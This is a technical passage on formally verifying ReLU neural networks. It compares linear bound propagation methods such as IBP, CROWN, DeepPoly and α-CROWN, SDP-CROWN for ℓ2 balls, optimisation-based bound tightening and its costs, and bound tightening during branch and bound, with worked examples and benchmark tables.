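Lyu and colleagues prove that IBP is itself a form of backward substitution, with the horizontal lines a ≤ max(u, 0) and a ≥ max(l, 0). They also show that moving a line closer to the ReLU everywhere between l and u never loosens the result. With α = 0, the lower line for an unstable neuron is the same as IBP's and the upper line is closer to the ReLU, so the bounds are never looser than IBP's. With a positive α, the lower line drops below IBP's wherever z is negative, so the bounds can be looser than IBP's.

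A positive α can still be worthwhile, since a ≥ αz is closer to the ReLU than a ≥ 0 wherever z is positive. CROWN and DeepPoly both choose the slope that leaves the smallest area between the two lines. That area is

½(u − l)[(1 − α)u − αl].

The area changes linearly with α, so it is smallest at α = 1 if u is larger than −l, and at α = 0 if u is smaller. If u = −l, every slope α gives the same area. In that case, CROWN's published rule sets α = 1 and DeepPoly's sets α = 0.

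Both first-layer neurons of the running network are ties of this kind. DeepPoly's choice gives y ≥ 0.2, which proves the property, while CROWN's gives y ≥ −0.8, which is looser than IBP's bound. The area therefore doesn't reliably predict how tight a particular bound will be. Exact ties are rare in trained networks, so this example doesn't show that DeepPoly is better in general.

No fixed rule for choosing slopes can be best for every bound, because the best slope for a given ReLU can differ between the neurons being bounded. Suppose that x lies in [−1, 1] and that a = ReLU(x) is bounded below by αx. For a lower bound on a, the best choice is α = 0, which gives 0, while α = 1 gives −1. For a lower bound on a − x, the best choice is α = 1, because the minimum of (α − 1)x is 0 for α = 1 and −1 for α = 0.

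### Optimizing the slopes

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the slopes as variables and adjusts them by gradient descent, a method now known as α-CROWN. It searches for the slopes that give the largest minimum over the box for a lower bound, or the smallest maximum for an upper bound. After each step, it moves any slope outside [0, 1] back to the nearest endpoint.

For the upper bound on z₄, the search could start at α = 1, where the bound is 1 + 2α = 3 and its derivative is 2. One gradient step of size 0.5 moves α to 0 and lowers the bound to 2. On real networks the search may miss the best slopes, but this only makes the bound looser. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the program can stop at any point.

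The slopes affect the output bounds directly, in the last backward pass, and indirectly, through the hidden bounds that set the upper lines. The table shows both effects on the lower bound for y in the running network, after the method has shown that a₃ is zero.

| Bounds used for z₄ | α = 1 in the last pass | α = 0 in the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| [−3, 3], from α = 1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| [−2, 2], from α = 0 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

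Improving either one alone isn't enough for a proof, so Xu and colleagues optimize both at once by following the gradient of the output bound back through the calculation of the hidden bounds. This can produce a tighter bound than a linear program with the triangle relaxation, because the linear program keeps l and u fixed. If the hidden bounds are fixed, the best slopes only match the linear program. In the running example, the linear program with IBP's hidden bounds gave y ≥ −0.05, and backward substitution with good slopes at every layer gives y ≥ 0.2.

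Luna uses separate slopes for each backward pass and optimizes the lower and upper output bounds separately. It doesn't directly optimize hidden bounds for tightness, so an optimization step may loosen one of them if that improves an output bound. LeCates and Wu therefore compare each new hidden bound with the best one so far and use the tighter of the two. When the old bound is tighter, the new one has no effect on the output, so its slopes would ordinarily receive a gradient of zero and stop improving. Luna avoids this by computing the gradient as if the new bound were still in use.

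Keeping the tighter of two bounds is always sound, since no allowed input violates either, and it takes only one comparison per bound. If a verifier used CROWN's slopes in the running example but kept IBP's bounds on z₄, the lower bound on y would rise from −0.8 to −0.3.

### How the methods are related

Researchers developed several of these methods independently, and they differ mainly in how they treat an unstable ReLU.

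Like the methods above, symbolic interval methods store linear expressions in the inputs. The simplest keep these expressions through stable neurons but replace the output of an unstable neuron with constant bounds. The interval arithmetic of Xiao and colleagues, which merges layers across active neurons, has the same limitation. Both first-layer neurons in the running network are unstable, so neither approach improves on IBP's bounds for z₃ and z₄. Later symbolic methods use sloping lines for unstable neurons too.

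Eric Wong and Zico Kolter started from the linear program with the triangle relaxation. Every linear program has a dual, a second optimization problem in which any allowed solution gives a valid bound on the first. A verifier can therefore choose a reasonable dual solution and get a valid bound without running a solver. According to Xu and colleagues, the slopes α are equivalent to the dual variables. The line a ≥ αz is a weighted average of the triangle's two lower limits, with weight α on a ≥ z and weight 1 − α on a ≥ 0. Optimizing α finds the weights that give the tightest bound.

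Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, α = u/(u − l). CROWN generalizes Fast-Lin by letting the two slopes differ.

A zonotope method also uses parallel lines but works forward. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, built one called DeepZ. It writes each neuron as a constant plus multiples of shared variables that each lie between −1 and 1. Linear layers only add and scale these expressions, so they lose nothing. Each unstable ReLU adds a new variable for its error. In the running network,

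a₁ = 0.5z₁ + 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and a₂ = 0.5z₂ + 0.5 + 0.5e₂,

so z₃ = x₁ − 2.5 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, which lies between −4.5 and −0.5. All later neurons share e₁ and e₂, so errors can cancel as well. The expressions get longer with every unstable neuron.

This table applies each method's published rule to the running network, without combining bounds from different methods:

| Method | Lower line for a₁ and a₂ | z₃ | z₄ | Lower bound on y |
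|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | constant, 0 | [−3.5, 0.5] | [−2, 2] | −0.3 |
| Fast-Lin, zonotope | 0.5z | [−4.5, −0.5] | [−2, 2] | 0.2 |
| CROWN | z | [−5.5, −0.5] | [−3, 3] | −0.8 |
| DeepPoly | 0 | [−3.5, −0.5] | [−2, 2] | 0.2 |
| Exact | | [−3.5, −1.5] | [−2, 2] | 0.2 |

All the linear methods give the same upper bound on z₃, because this bound depends only on the upper lines. α-CROWN can start from CROWN's slopes and improve them until it reaches 0.2.

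### Tightness and time compared with IBP

Lyu and colleagues timed five methods on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, using one graphics card. The network had ordinary training.

| Method | Average time per image |
|---|---|
| IBP | 0.006 s |
| IBP, then one full backward pass (CROWN-IBP) | 0.011 s |
| Forward linear bounds | 0.027 s |
| Forward linear bounds, then one full backward pass | 0.032 s |
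| CROWN | 0.25 s |

CROWN took about 40 times as long as IBP, far less than expected from the operation counts for wide, fully connected networks. Its bounds are much tighter on networks like this one. For a larger CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* reports that forward linear bounds were 10 to 1,000 times tighter than IBP's. Full CROWN was impractical on that network because it needed more than the graphics card's 12 GB of memory and took about half an hour per image on a CPU.

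The result was very different for a network of the same shape that Lyu and colleagues had trained with IBP. The table shows verified error, the percentage of images for which a method failed to prove that the network stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 8/255.

| Method | Slopes chosen by area | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP (no slopes) | 70.10% | 70.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | 70.01% |
| Forward linear bounds | 100% | 70.05% |
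| Forward linear bounds, then one full backward pass | 99.99% | 69.98% |

With slopes chosen by area, every linear method did worse than IBP, and the average lower bound on the margin between class scores fell from 2.1 to about −246,000 for the forward method. With α = 0, all three linear methods did slightly better than IBP, as the theorem guarantees. The gain is small because most neurons in this network are always inactive, and all the methods treat those identically. On the ordinarily trained networks, where IBP leaves more than 95% of neurons unstable, choosing slopes by area usually gave tighter bounds than α = 0. The best fixed rule therefore depends on how the network was trained, which is a reason to optimize the slopes or to compute several bounds and keep the best.

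The gain from allowing two different slopes is smaller. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* searches for the largest change per pixel that CROWN and Fast-Lin can each certify, using 100 images and a random wrong label for each. On a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN certified changes 21% larger than Fast-Lin did, but took 3.6 seconds instead of Fast-Lin's 1.5. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven such layers, the changes were 26% larger and the time rose from 9 to 17 seconds.

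### A recent implementation

Memory is less of an obstacle today. LeCates and Wu ran Luna on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from the 2025 verification competition. They compared it with auto_LiRPA, the Python library that computes bounds for the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN. Both programs optimized slopes for 20 steps on a graphics card with 80 GB of memory, and both finished every problem. The table shows the average width of the output bounds for five of the sets.

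| Benchmark | Width, Luna | Width, auto_LiRPA | Time, Luna | Time, auto_LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 863.74 | 879.27 | 3.9 s | 13.1 s |
| CIFAR-100 images | 4.23 | 4.23 | 13.3 s | 25.4 s |
| LinearizeNN (controllers) | 43.44 | 48.35 | 5.0 s | 11.9 s |
| CORA (images) | 12,073.44 | 12,067.99 | 5.3 s | 11.9 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 293.12 | 303.24 | 14.5 s | 21.2 s |

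Over all 11 sets, Luna's bounds were tighter on six, equal on four and looser on one. The largest improvement was about 10%. Since both programs implement α-CROWN, the differences come from details such as how they store slopes and whether they retain earlier hidden bounds. LeCates and Wu didn't test these details one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

Part of Luna's speed advantage over auto_LiRPA comes from faster startup. On two tiny networks, Luna took 0.53 seconds and auto_LiRPA about 4.8, nearly all of it to start the program. Startup time accounts for most of the difference on small problems, such as a set of sentence classifiers that took Luna 0.47 seconds and auto_LiRPA 5.10 seconds without a graphics card. It can't account for the 12-second difference on the CIFAR-100 networks, which have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

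Zonotopes can also handle large networks. Singh and colleagues report that, on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, DeepZ verified 97% of images against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, in an average of 133 seconds.

### Input balls and SDP-CROWN

Linear bounds are much less effective when the input set is an ℓ₂ ball. The last step of the substitution handles the ball exactly, but the lines around the ReLUs still have to hold for every combination of pre-activations between l and u, including many that no input in the ball can produce.

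Suppose the inputs of the running network lie in the disc with radius 1 instead of the box. The bounds on z₁ and z₂ are then ±√2, and each upper line is a ≤ 0.5z + √2/2. Backward substitution gives

z₃ ≤ x₁ + √2 − 3.5 ≤ −1.09,

which is better than the −0.67 from intervals but above the exact value of −1.5. The lines allow for the corner z₁ = z₂ = √2, although the reachable pairs form a disc with radius √2 that doesn't contain this corner.

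Treating the two neurons together removes the error. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2,

a₁ + a₂ = 0.5(z₁ + z₂) + 0.5(|z₁| + |z₂|).

On the disc, |z₁| + |z₂| is at most 2, so the last term is at most 1. This reduces the combined offset from √2 to 1 and gives z₃ ≤ x₁ + 1 − 3.5 ≤ −1.5, where the upper bound of −1.5 is exact.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) computes offsets of this kind for whole layers. It encloses the pre-activations in an ellipsoid as well as a box, and uses a semidefinite relaxation to derive an offset that is valid where the two overlap. The rest of the backward substitution is unchanged. The bound can be up to √n times tighter than ordinary linear bounds for a network with one neuron and an n-dimensional ball centred at zero. The method ran on networks with more than 2 million parameters and 65,000 neurons, which are too large for standard semidefinite solvers.

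The ellipsoids have to be upright, with their axes parallel to the coordinate axes. A weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid, so the method must enclose the tilted one in a new upright one at each layer, which causes the wrapping effect again. If two neurons have nearly the same weights, their reachable pairs form a thin ellipse along the diagonal, and any upright ellipse around it is far too wide across the diagonal. The enclosures stay fairly tight if the network was trained with Lipschitz regularization, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify a change. Otherwise they can become very loose.

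*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted shape by describing the pre-activations as Wx + b for every x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. It requires the linear bound to hold only where this set overlaps the box and the upright ellipsoid. It also optimizes the slopes freely, whereas SDP-CROWN took its slopes from α-CROWN's lines, which can fit the smaller region poorly.

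The tilted shape leads to a condition that a certain matrix M has no eigenvalue above a number σ. Checking this exactly at every step would be too slow. Chiu and colleagues use the fact that no eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix exceeds the largest value, over its rows, of

Mᵢᵢ + Σ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|, summed over all j other than i,

for any positive scaling factors l₁, l₂ and so on (these are not pre-activation bounds). A σ at least this large is therefore safe, and the program adjusts the scaling factors to make the required σ as small as it can. In convolutional layers most entries of M are zero, because two inputs interact only if they share a window of the convolution.

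The table shows the percentage of images that each method verified, with the average time in brackets. The upper limit comes from an attack that looks for counterexamples, so no sound verifier can exceed it.

| Network and ℓ₂ radius | Upper limit | Affine-image version | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With Lipschitz regularization* | | | | |
| Digits, fully connected, 1.0 | 50.5% | 44% (2.1 s) | 32.5% (1.9 s) | 1.5% (1.4 s) |
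| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5% | 66.5% (7.7 s) | 63.5% (38.5 s) | 2.5% (11.1 s) |
| *Without it* | | | | |
| Digits, CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 98% | 69% (10.1 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 3% (2.3 s) |
| Digits, CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 98.5% | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 0% (2.5 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 75.5% | 51.5% (21.1 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 5% (2.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5% | 39.5% (24.6 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 0.5% (2.5 s) |

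α-CROWN verifies almost nothing here even though it optimizes its slopes, because no choice of slope can make up for a region that is much too large. The affine-image version helps most on the networks without Lipschitz regularization, as the argument about tilted ellipsoids predicts. On the CIFAR-10 networks in that group it takes about three times as long as SDP-CROWN, and it still leaves a gap of 24 percentage points to the upper limit on both. Some of the remaining images may have counterexamples that the attack missed, but not all of them do, since adding branch and bound raised the verified shares to 61.5% and 49%.

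## When is it worth solving an optimisation problem for each neuron?

Optimisation-based bound tightening (OBBT) uses a solver to minimise a neuron's pre-activation, which gives the lower bound l, and to maximise it, which gives the upper bound u. These bounds can be much tighter than interval bounds, but a network with 1,000 hidden neurons may need 2,000 solves. The solves are worthwhile if they save more time later than they take, or if they allow a proof that would otherwise fail.

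### Two solves per neuron

The program computes bounds one layer at a time, starting from the input. To bound a neuron in layer k, it gives the solver the input box, the weights and biases up to that neuron, and constraints that describe the ReLUs in layers 1 to k − 1. Those constraints contain l and u for every earlier unstable neuron, so tighter bounds in one layer also tighten the constraints for the next. Bounds within a layer don't depend on each other, so the program can compute them in parallel.

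Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, tested several versions of this procedure. The exact version describes each earlier ReLU with the big-M encoding and solves a mixed-integer program, which has more 0-1 variables with each layer. The linear-program version uses the triangle relaxation instead, which is much faster and gives sound but usually looser bounds. The linear-program version is the usual choice, according to *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026).

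In the running example, the linear program gives z₃ an upper bound of −0.5, the same as linear bound propagation. The mixed-integer program gives the exact bound of −1.5. Either bound is enough to prove that the neuron is always inactive, and the proof requires nothing more, so the extra computation for the exact bound doesn't help.

A small change to the network makes the exact bound useful. If the bias of z₃ were −2.5 instead of −3.5, all the upper bounds on z₃ would rise by 1, and the linear program could no longer determine the sign of z₃. For this changed network, the table shows the upper bound on z₃ and the resulting lower bound on y from a final linear program with the triangle relaxation.

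| Method for z₃ | Bias −3.5: z₃ | Bias −3.5: y | Bias −2.5: z₃ | Bias −2.5: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | ≤ 0.5 | ≥ −0.05 | ≤ 1.5 | ≥ −0.55 |
| Linear program | ≤ −0.5 | ≥ 0.2 | ≤ 0.5 | ≥ −0.13 |
| Exact | ≤ −1.5 | ≥ 0.2 | ≤ −0.5 | ≥ 0.2 |

With the changed bias, only the exact bound on z₃ leads to a proof.

### Why a solver can stop early

A mixed-integer solver maximizing a pre-activation tracks the largest value it has found at an actual input, which may be below the true maximum. It also tracks a dual bound, an upper limit on what any remaining subproblem could give, which is never below the true maximum. If time runs out, only the dual bound is a sound value for u. When the solver is minimizing, the dual bound is never above the true minimum, so it is a sound lower bound.

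For z₃ with its original bias, the first linear program gives a dual bound of −0.5. If the solver then splits the first ReLU, the inactive case gives −1.5 and the active case still gives −0.5, so the dual bound stays at −0.5. Splitting the second ReLU in the active case gives −1.5 on both sides, and the search ends after five linear programs. The solver could have stopped at any point with a sound bound. But if the only input it had tried was (0.5, 0), its best value would be −2.5, which is too low to be a sound upper bound.

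The same is true within a single linear program, because any feasible dual solution gives a sound bound. A dual solution assigns a multiplier to each constraint, and adding up the multiplied constraints gives the bound. For z₃, adding x₁ ≤ 1 to the earlier result z₃ ≤ x₁ − 1.5 gives the best bound, −0.5. A solver that also added half of x₂ ≤ 1 and half of −x₂ ≤ 1 would get 0.5, which is IBP's bound.

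In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) use an exact method that stops the solver after an hour. If it hasn't finished, they use its dual bound, which is still valid. If the solver hasn't produced a dual bound, they use a formula that takes less computation.

### Progressive tightening

Most neurons don't need a solver at all. Tjeng and colleagues try the available methods in order of cost and stop as soon as the sign of the pre-activation is settled:

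```
best_l = -infinity, best_u = +infinity

for each method, cheapest first:
    best_u = min(best_u, upper bound from the method)
    if best_u <= 0: return best_l, best_u     # always inactive
    best_l = max(best_l, lower bound from the method)
    if best_l >= 0: return best_l, best_u     # always active

return best_l, best_u                         # still unstable
```

Stopping there loses nothing, because the description of a stable ReLU is exact. Over an input box, the program also skips the solver for the first layer, because interval bounds are exact there. Similarly, in max pooling, the program can drop an input whose upper bound is no higher than another input's lower bound, because that input is never needed for the maximum.

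Bounding all four hidden neurons of the running example with linear programs would take eight solves, while progressive tightening takes three. The first layer needs none, and z₃ needs only one because its upper bound of −0.5 shows that it is always negative, so its lower bound is unnecessary. The other two solves are for z₄, and they only confirm its interval bounds of −2 and 2. Evaluating the network at the inputs (1, −1) and (1, 1) would have confirmed these bounds with almost no computation, because z₄ equals −2 at the first and 2 at the second.

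### Comparing the cost with the saving

Tightening saves time overall if

time spent on bounds < number of queries × time saved per query.

A query is one verification or optimisation problem that uses the bounds. The number of queries matters because a program can often reuse one set of bounds, for example to check several properties over the same input box.

Badilla and colleagues compared three kinds of bounds on 96 networks for handwritten digits, covering every combination of four architectures, two kinds of regularization, three regularization strengths and four thresholds for removing small weights. Their "strong" bounds are exact if the solver finishes, their "weak" bounds come from linear programs, and their "naive" bounds come from a matrix norm. The naive formula multiplies this norm, which is the largest row sum of absolute weights in a layer, by the largest upper limit on the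 layer's inputs, then adds the largest absolute bias. Every neuron in the layer gets the same symmetric interval, so the naive bounds are looser than those from the sign split. In the running network, z₃ and z₄ would both get [−7.5, 7.5], whereas IBP gives them [−3.5, 0.5] and [−2, 2].

The weak bounds were close to the strong ones and took much less time to compute. In the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, a weak bound was twice the size of the strong one. The relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer.

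Badilla and colleagues then used the bounds in verification problems with a one-hour limit, on one network of each architecture and ten images. They solved the most problems to optimality with strong bounds. But if a solution within 1% of optimal counts as a success, weak bounds did best overall, including on networks with two layers of 800 neurons. Strong bounds did best on the deepest networks, and naive bounds did as well as the others on shallow networks. The one-hour limit excluded the time spent computing the bounds, which favours the strong bounds.

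The good results for naive bounds are surprising, since a symmetric interval can never show that a neuron is stable. A likely explanation is that commercial solvers tighten bounds themselves before the search. IBP would presumably do at least as well as the naive bounds on these networks, but the study didn't test it.

In Plate and colleagues' tests on 1,080 networks, replacing interval bounds with linear-program bounds reduced solving time to 57% of the original (a geometric mean). For a single query, tightening therefore saves time overall only if it takes less than 43% of the original solving time, or 4.3 seconds for a ten-second problem. A network with ten layers of 50 neurons needs up to 900 linear programs after the first layer, so each would have to take less than 5 milliseconds. Plate and colleagues left out exact bounds because they expected the time needed to compute them to quickly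 exceed the time saved.

### Controllers over several time steps

Exact bounds can be worthwhile when the problem is deep and the program reuses them. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) studied small networks that control a linear system with four state variables. To find which states the system can reach after several steps, they chained one copy of the network per step, which turns even a shallow controller into a deep network. A good controller brings the system back toward its target, so the true range of states should shrink. In their plot of one controller over three steps, only the exact bounds shrank. The others grew exponentially, with IBP's growing much faster than the rest.

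The table shows averages for 100 controllers with six layers of ten neurons, over four time steps. The goal of each query is to find how far the state can move in one direction. The solving times cover only the problems that every method solved within an hour.

| Bounds | Bounding | Solving | Total for one query | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.03 s | 996 s | 996 s | 76 |
| CROWN | 1.4 s | 933 s | 935 s | 73 |
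| α-CROWN | 65 s | 572 s | 637 s | 82 |
| One layer at a time | 1.7 s | 809 s | 811 s | 76 |
| Linear program, big-M | 9.4 s | 423 s | 433 s | 86 |
| Linear program, four groups | 85 s | 272 s | 357 s | 96 |
| Exact | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 1,132 s | 100 |

The four-group version divides each neuron's inputs into four groups and uses a relaxation that is tighter than the triangle but looser than the full relaxation of a ReLU with its linear layer. The one-layer version follows *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024), which splits the large problem for each neuron into smaller ones. The computation needed for the one-layer version grows only linearly with depth, but here it saved relatively little solving time.

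For one query, exact bounds take longer in total than IBP. For four or more, they are the fastest option in the table, because each further query takes about 6 seconds instead of 272. Enclosing the reachable states in a polytope takes at least five directions in four dimensions, so a program would often need at least five queries. For controllers with a single layer of 60 neurons, the same calculation gives a break-even point of 19 queries. These figures are rough because they use averages and leave out the hardest problems.

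Sosnin and Tsay also computed the largest difference between a network and the conventional controller that it imitates. This problem involves only one copy of the network, and computing exact bounds for the six-layer controllers took 5.5 seconds. These bounds reduced the average solving time from 1,238 to 885 seconds, so computing them saved time even for a single query.

The two studies suggest using the most computation in different layers, but neither group tested its suggestion. Badilla and colleagues suggest naive bounds for the first layers, linear programs for the middle layers and exact bounds for the last layers, where linear programs are loosest. Sosnin and Tsay suggest combinations such as tight methods in early layers and fast methods in later ones. Early layers have smaller problems, and tight bounds there help tighten every later bound.

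### Pruning the network instead

If the network can be changed, pruning weights or whole neurons that contribute little can tighten interval bounds without solving any extra optimisation problems. Pruning suits networks that replace a slow simulation inside an optimisation problem, where a slightly different network may work just as well. It doesn't help to verify a fixed network, because a proof about the pruned network may not hold for the original.

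*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* tested pruning on 1,040 networks, of which 780 approximate a standard test function and 260 a chemical process. Pruning made the optimisation one to four orders of magnitude faster. In the largest deep networks, with 20 layers of 102 neurons, the average interval was about 10¹⁰ wide before pruning, and the most effective method reduced it by up to ten orders of magnitude. Tightening the original bounds with linear programs would have taken up to 4,080 solves. Tighter bounds account for only part of the speed-up, since pruning also removes 0-1 variables and makes each linear program smaller.

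Setting weights to zero, with the others fixed, never widens the pre-activation intervals in the first layer that changes. It can widen intervals in later layers, although the paper states a theorem that it never does. For example, if z = a₁ − a₂, with a₁ in [0, 1] and a₂ in [1, 2], then z lies in [−2, 0] and the neuron always outputs zero. Removing the second weight narrows z to [0, 1], but the output can now be anything from 0 to 1, which can widen intervals in the next layer. In the experiments, average widths still fell consistently as pruning increased, even after retraining.

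Pruning adds computation because it involves several rounds of training. In the study, light pruning or none at all was sometimes the better choice for a single optimization problem.

Some applications don't need pre-activation bounds. *DCEmbed* (Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues, 2026) represents a ReLU network as the difference of two convex functions and improves a solution step by step, without big-M constants. On the paper's largest planning problems, this reached the best solution about five times faster than a standard exact encoding. But it is a local search, so it can't prove that no better solution exists, as verification requires.

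### The convex relaxation barrier

Linear programs for every neuron also have a limit that more computing time can't remove, which Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) call a convex relaxation barrier. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, they proved that a large family of methods can't give tighter bounds than these linear programs. The family includes CROWN, DeepPoly, zonotopes and the dual method of Wong and Kolter, all of which relax each ReLU separately.

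Experiments that solved the linear programs for every neuron, to see how much the faster methods could still improve, took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The first column of percentages is the share of images for which an attack found an error. The others show the share that each method failed to prove robust.

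| Training and change per pixel | Attack | Exact solver | Linear programs | Fast dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 4.2% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

On the adversarially trained network with changes of up to 0.1, the linear programs proved about 10% more of the images robust than the fast method did. The exact solver proved another 27% robust, even though it ran out of time on some images. No method in the family can prove robustness for that additional 27%. This barrier matters much less for the last network, because its training minimized an error bound from the same relaxation.

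The barrier doesn't apply to exact bounds or to relaxations that treat several neurons together. In the running network with the changed bias, the barrier keeps the upper bound on z₃ at 0.5 or above, but the mixed-integer program lowers it to −0.5. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), some leading verifiers now add constraints that link several neurons but still rely on bound propagation to handle large networks.

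### Making only a few ReLUs exact

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) solves a mixed-integer program for each neuron that describes only a few earlier ReLUs exactly and uses the triangle relaxation for the rest. The solving time is therefore exponential only in the number of exact ReLUs. It chooses these ReLUs by solving one linear program and using the solution to estimate how much treating each ReLU exactly would improve the bound. For the same accuracy, this needs about a sixth as many 0-1 variables as an earlier selection rule.

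The choice of which ReLUs to make exact matters because some tighten the bound only in combination. For z₃ in the running network, making only one of the two first-layer ReLUs exact leaves the upper bound at −0.5, while making both exact lowers it to −1.5.

Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN briefly to settle the easy images, then used their method on the rest. They tested six image classifiers that weren't trained to be easy to verify. On the smallest, with 500 ReLUs, raising α,β-CROWN's time limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds increased the share of verified images only from 33% to 40%, although the attacks found errors on just 10%. A full mixed-integer program with a 10,000-second limit also verified 40% of images. Across the six networks, α,β-CROWN with the longer limit left 20% to 58% of images undecided, while the combined method left 8% to 15% undecided and took an average of 46 to 420 seconds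 per image.

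## How are the bounds tightened during branch and bound?

Each subproblem in branch and bound covers fewer inputs than the original problem, so the bounds on many neurons could be tighter. Verifiers have usually not tightened the hidden-layer bounds, because recomputing thousands of them for every subproblem takes too long. Newer methods achieve part of this tightening with much less computation.

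### What a split adds

Fixing z₁ as inactive in the running example sets a₁ to zero. Interval arithmetic then lowers the upper bound on z₃ from 0.5 to −1.5 and the upper bound on z₄ from 2 to 0. Both neurons are therefore inactive, and y equals 2.2 throughout this subproblem. Fixing z₁ as active does not change any later interval bounds, because a₁ can still be anything from 0 to 2.

But the active case does restrict the input to the half of the box where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. This can tighten bounds anywhere in the network, even in the layer of the split neuron. Suppose the first layer had another neuron with pre-activation x₁ + 2x₂. Its minimum over the whole box is −3, at (−1, −1), but the active case excludes that input because z₁ is −2 there. Over the remaining half, the minimum is −1, at (1, −1).

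A verifier that ignores the restriction is still sound, because bounds that hold for the whole box also hold for any part of it. According to *Clip-and-Verify*, existing implementations compute the hidden bounds once, for example with α-CROWN, and then improve only the output bound during the search. This saves time because there may be thousands of hidden neurons but only one output to bound once the property is merged into the last layer, and the number of subproblems can grow exponentially. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, 800 to 1,600 of them unstable, recomputing all the bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem. With fixed hidden bounds, a search on the CIFAR-100 networks from the verification competition takes about 5 milliseconds per subproblem.

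Fixed bounds may also cause the verifier to treat a neuron as unstable when it is stable in a subproblem. The verifier then relaxes the neuron unnecessarily and may even split it.

### Multipliers for the output bound

β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang, Huan Zhang and others published in 2021, uses the splits to tighten the output bound. If a subproblem fixes a neuron as active, z is at least 0 for all its inputs. For any β ≥ 0,

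y ≥ y − βz.

A lower bound on y − βz over the whole box is therefore a sound lower bound on y in the subproblem. For an inactive neuron, z is at most 0, so y ≥ y + βz by the same argument.

Handling the split adds one step to the backward substitution. When the program reaches the layer of the split neuron, it subtracts β from that neuron's coefficient in the active case, or adds β in the inactive case, and then continues to the input. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the program can optimize β and the slopes α together by gradient steps.

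For example, suppose a verifier keeps IBP's hidden bounds for the running network and fixes z₃ as active. Backward substitution without a multiplier gives y ≥ 2.7 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is at least 1.2. Adding a multiplier β changes the coefficient of z₃ from −1 to −1 − β and the bound to 1.2 + 0.5β. This bound grows without limit as β increases because the subproblem contains no inputs. If the constant in y were 0.9 instead of 2.2, the bound without a multiplier would be −0.1, and the verifier would have to keep splitting an empty subproblem. With β = 1, the bound would be 0.4, and the verifier could discard the subproblem.

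β-CROWN could tighten hidden bounds in the same way, but it would have to optimize separate multipliers for each of them.

### Turning splits into input constraints

The method in *Clip-and-Verify*, which is now part of the verifier α,β-CROWN, reuses results from the initial bound propagation. That pass produces two linear functions of the input for each unstable neuron, one that never exceeds z and one that is never below it. If a branch fixes the neuron as active, the upper function must be at least 0. If the branch fixes it as inactive, the lower function must be at most 0. Either way, the split becomes a linear constraint on the input,

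g·x + h ≤ 0.

The constraint describes the split exactly for a first-layer neuron, but for a later neuron it may keep some inputs that violate the split, which is sound but less precise. In the running example, linear bound propagation gives z₃ ≤ x₁ − 1.5. The active case therefore requires x₁ ≥ 1.5, which is impossible in the box, so the verifier can discard this case immediately.

If a network has few inputs, verifiers often split the input box instead of the neurons. The constraint used to tighten the bounds then comes from the output y. If bound propagation gives y ≥ p·x + q, the property y > 0 holds wherever p·x + q is positive, so the search can continue with only the inputs for which p·x + q ≤ 0.

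### The best bound under one constraint

Suppose we need a lower bound on a neuron's linear function p·x + q over a box with centre μ and radius r, given g·x + h ≤ 0. We could solve a linear program, as in OBBT, but a much faster method works when there is only one constraint.

For any β ≥ 0, the term β(g·x + h) is never positive at an allowed input, so adding it can only lower the function:

p·x + q ≥ (p + βg)·x + q + βh.

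The right side is linear in x, and the centre-radius formula gives its minimum over the box:

D(β) = (p + βg)·μ − Σ |pⱼ + βgⱼ|rⱼ + q + βh.

Each D(β) is a sound lower bound, so the largest is the tightest. By linear programming duality, this largest value equals the true minimum under the constraint, provided that some input satisfies the constraint.

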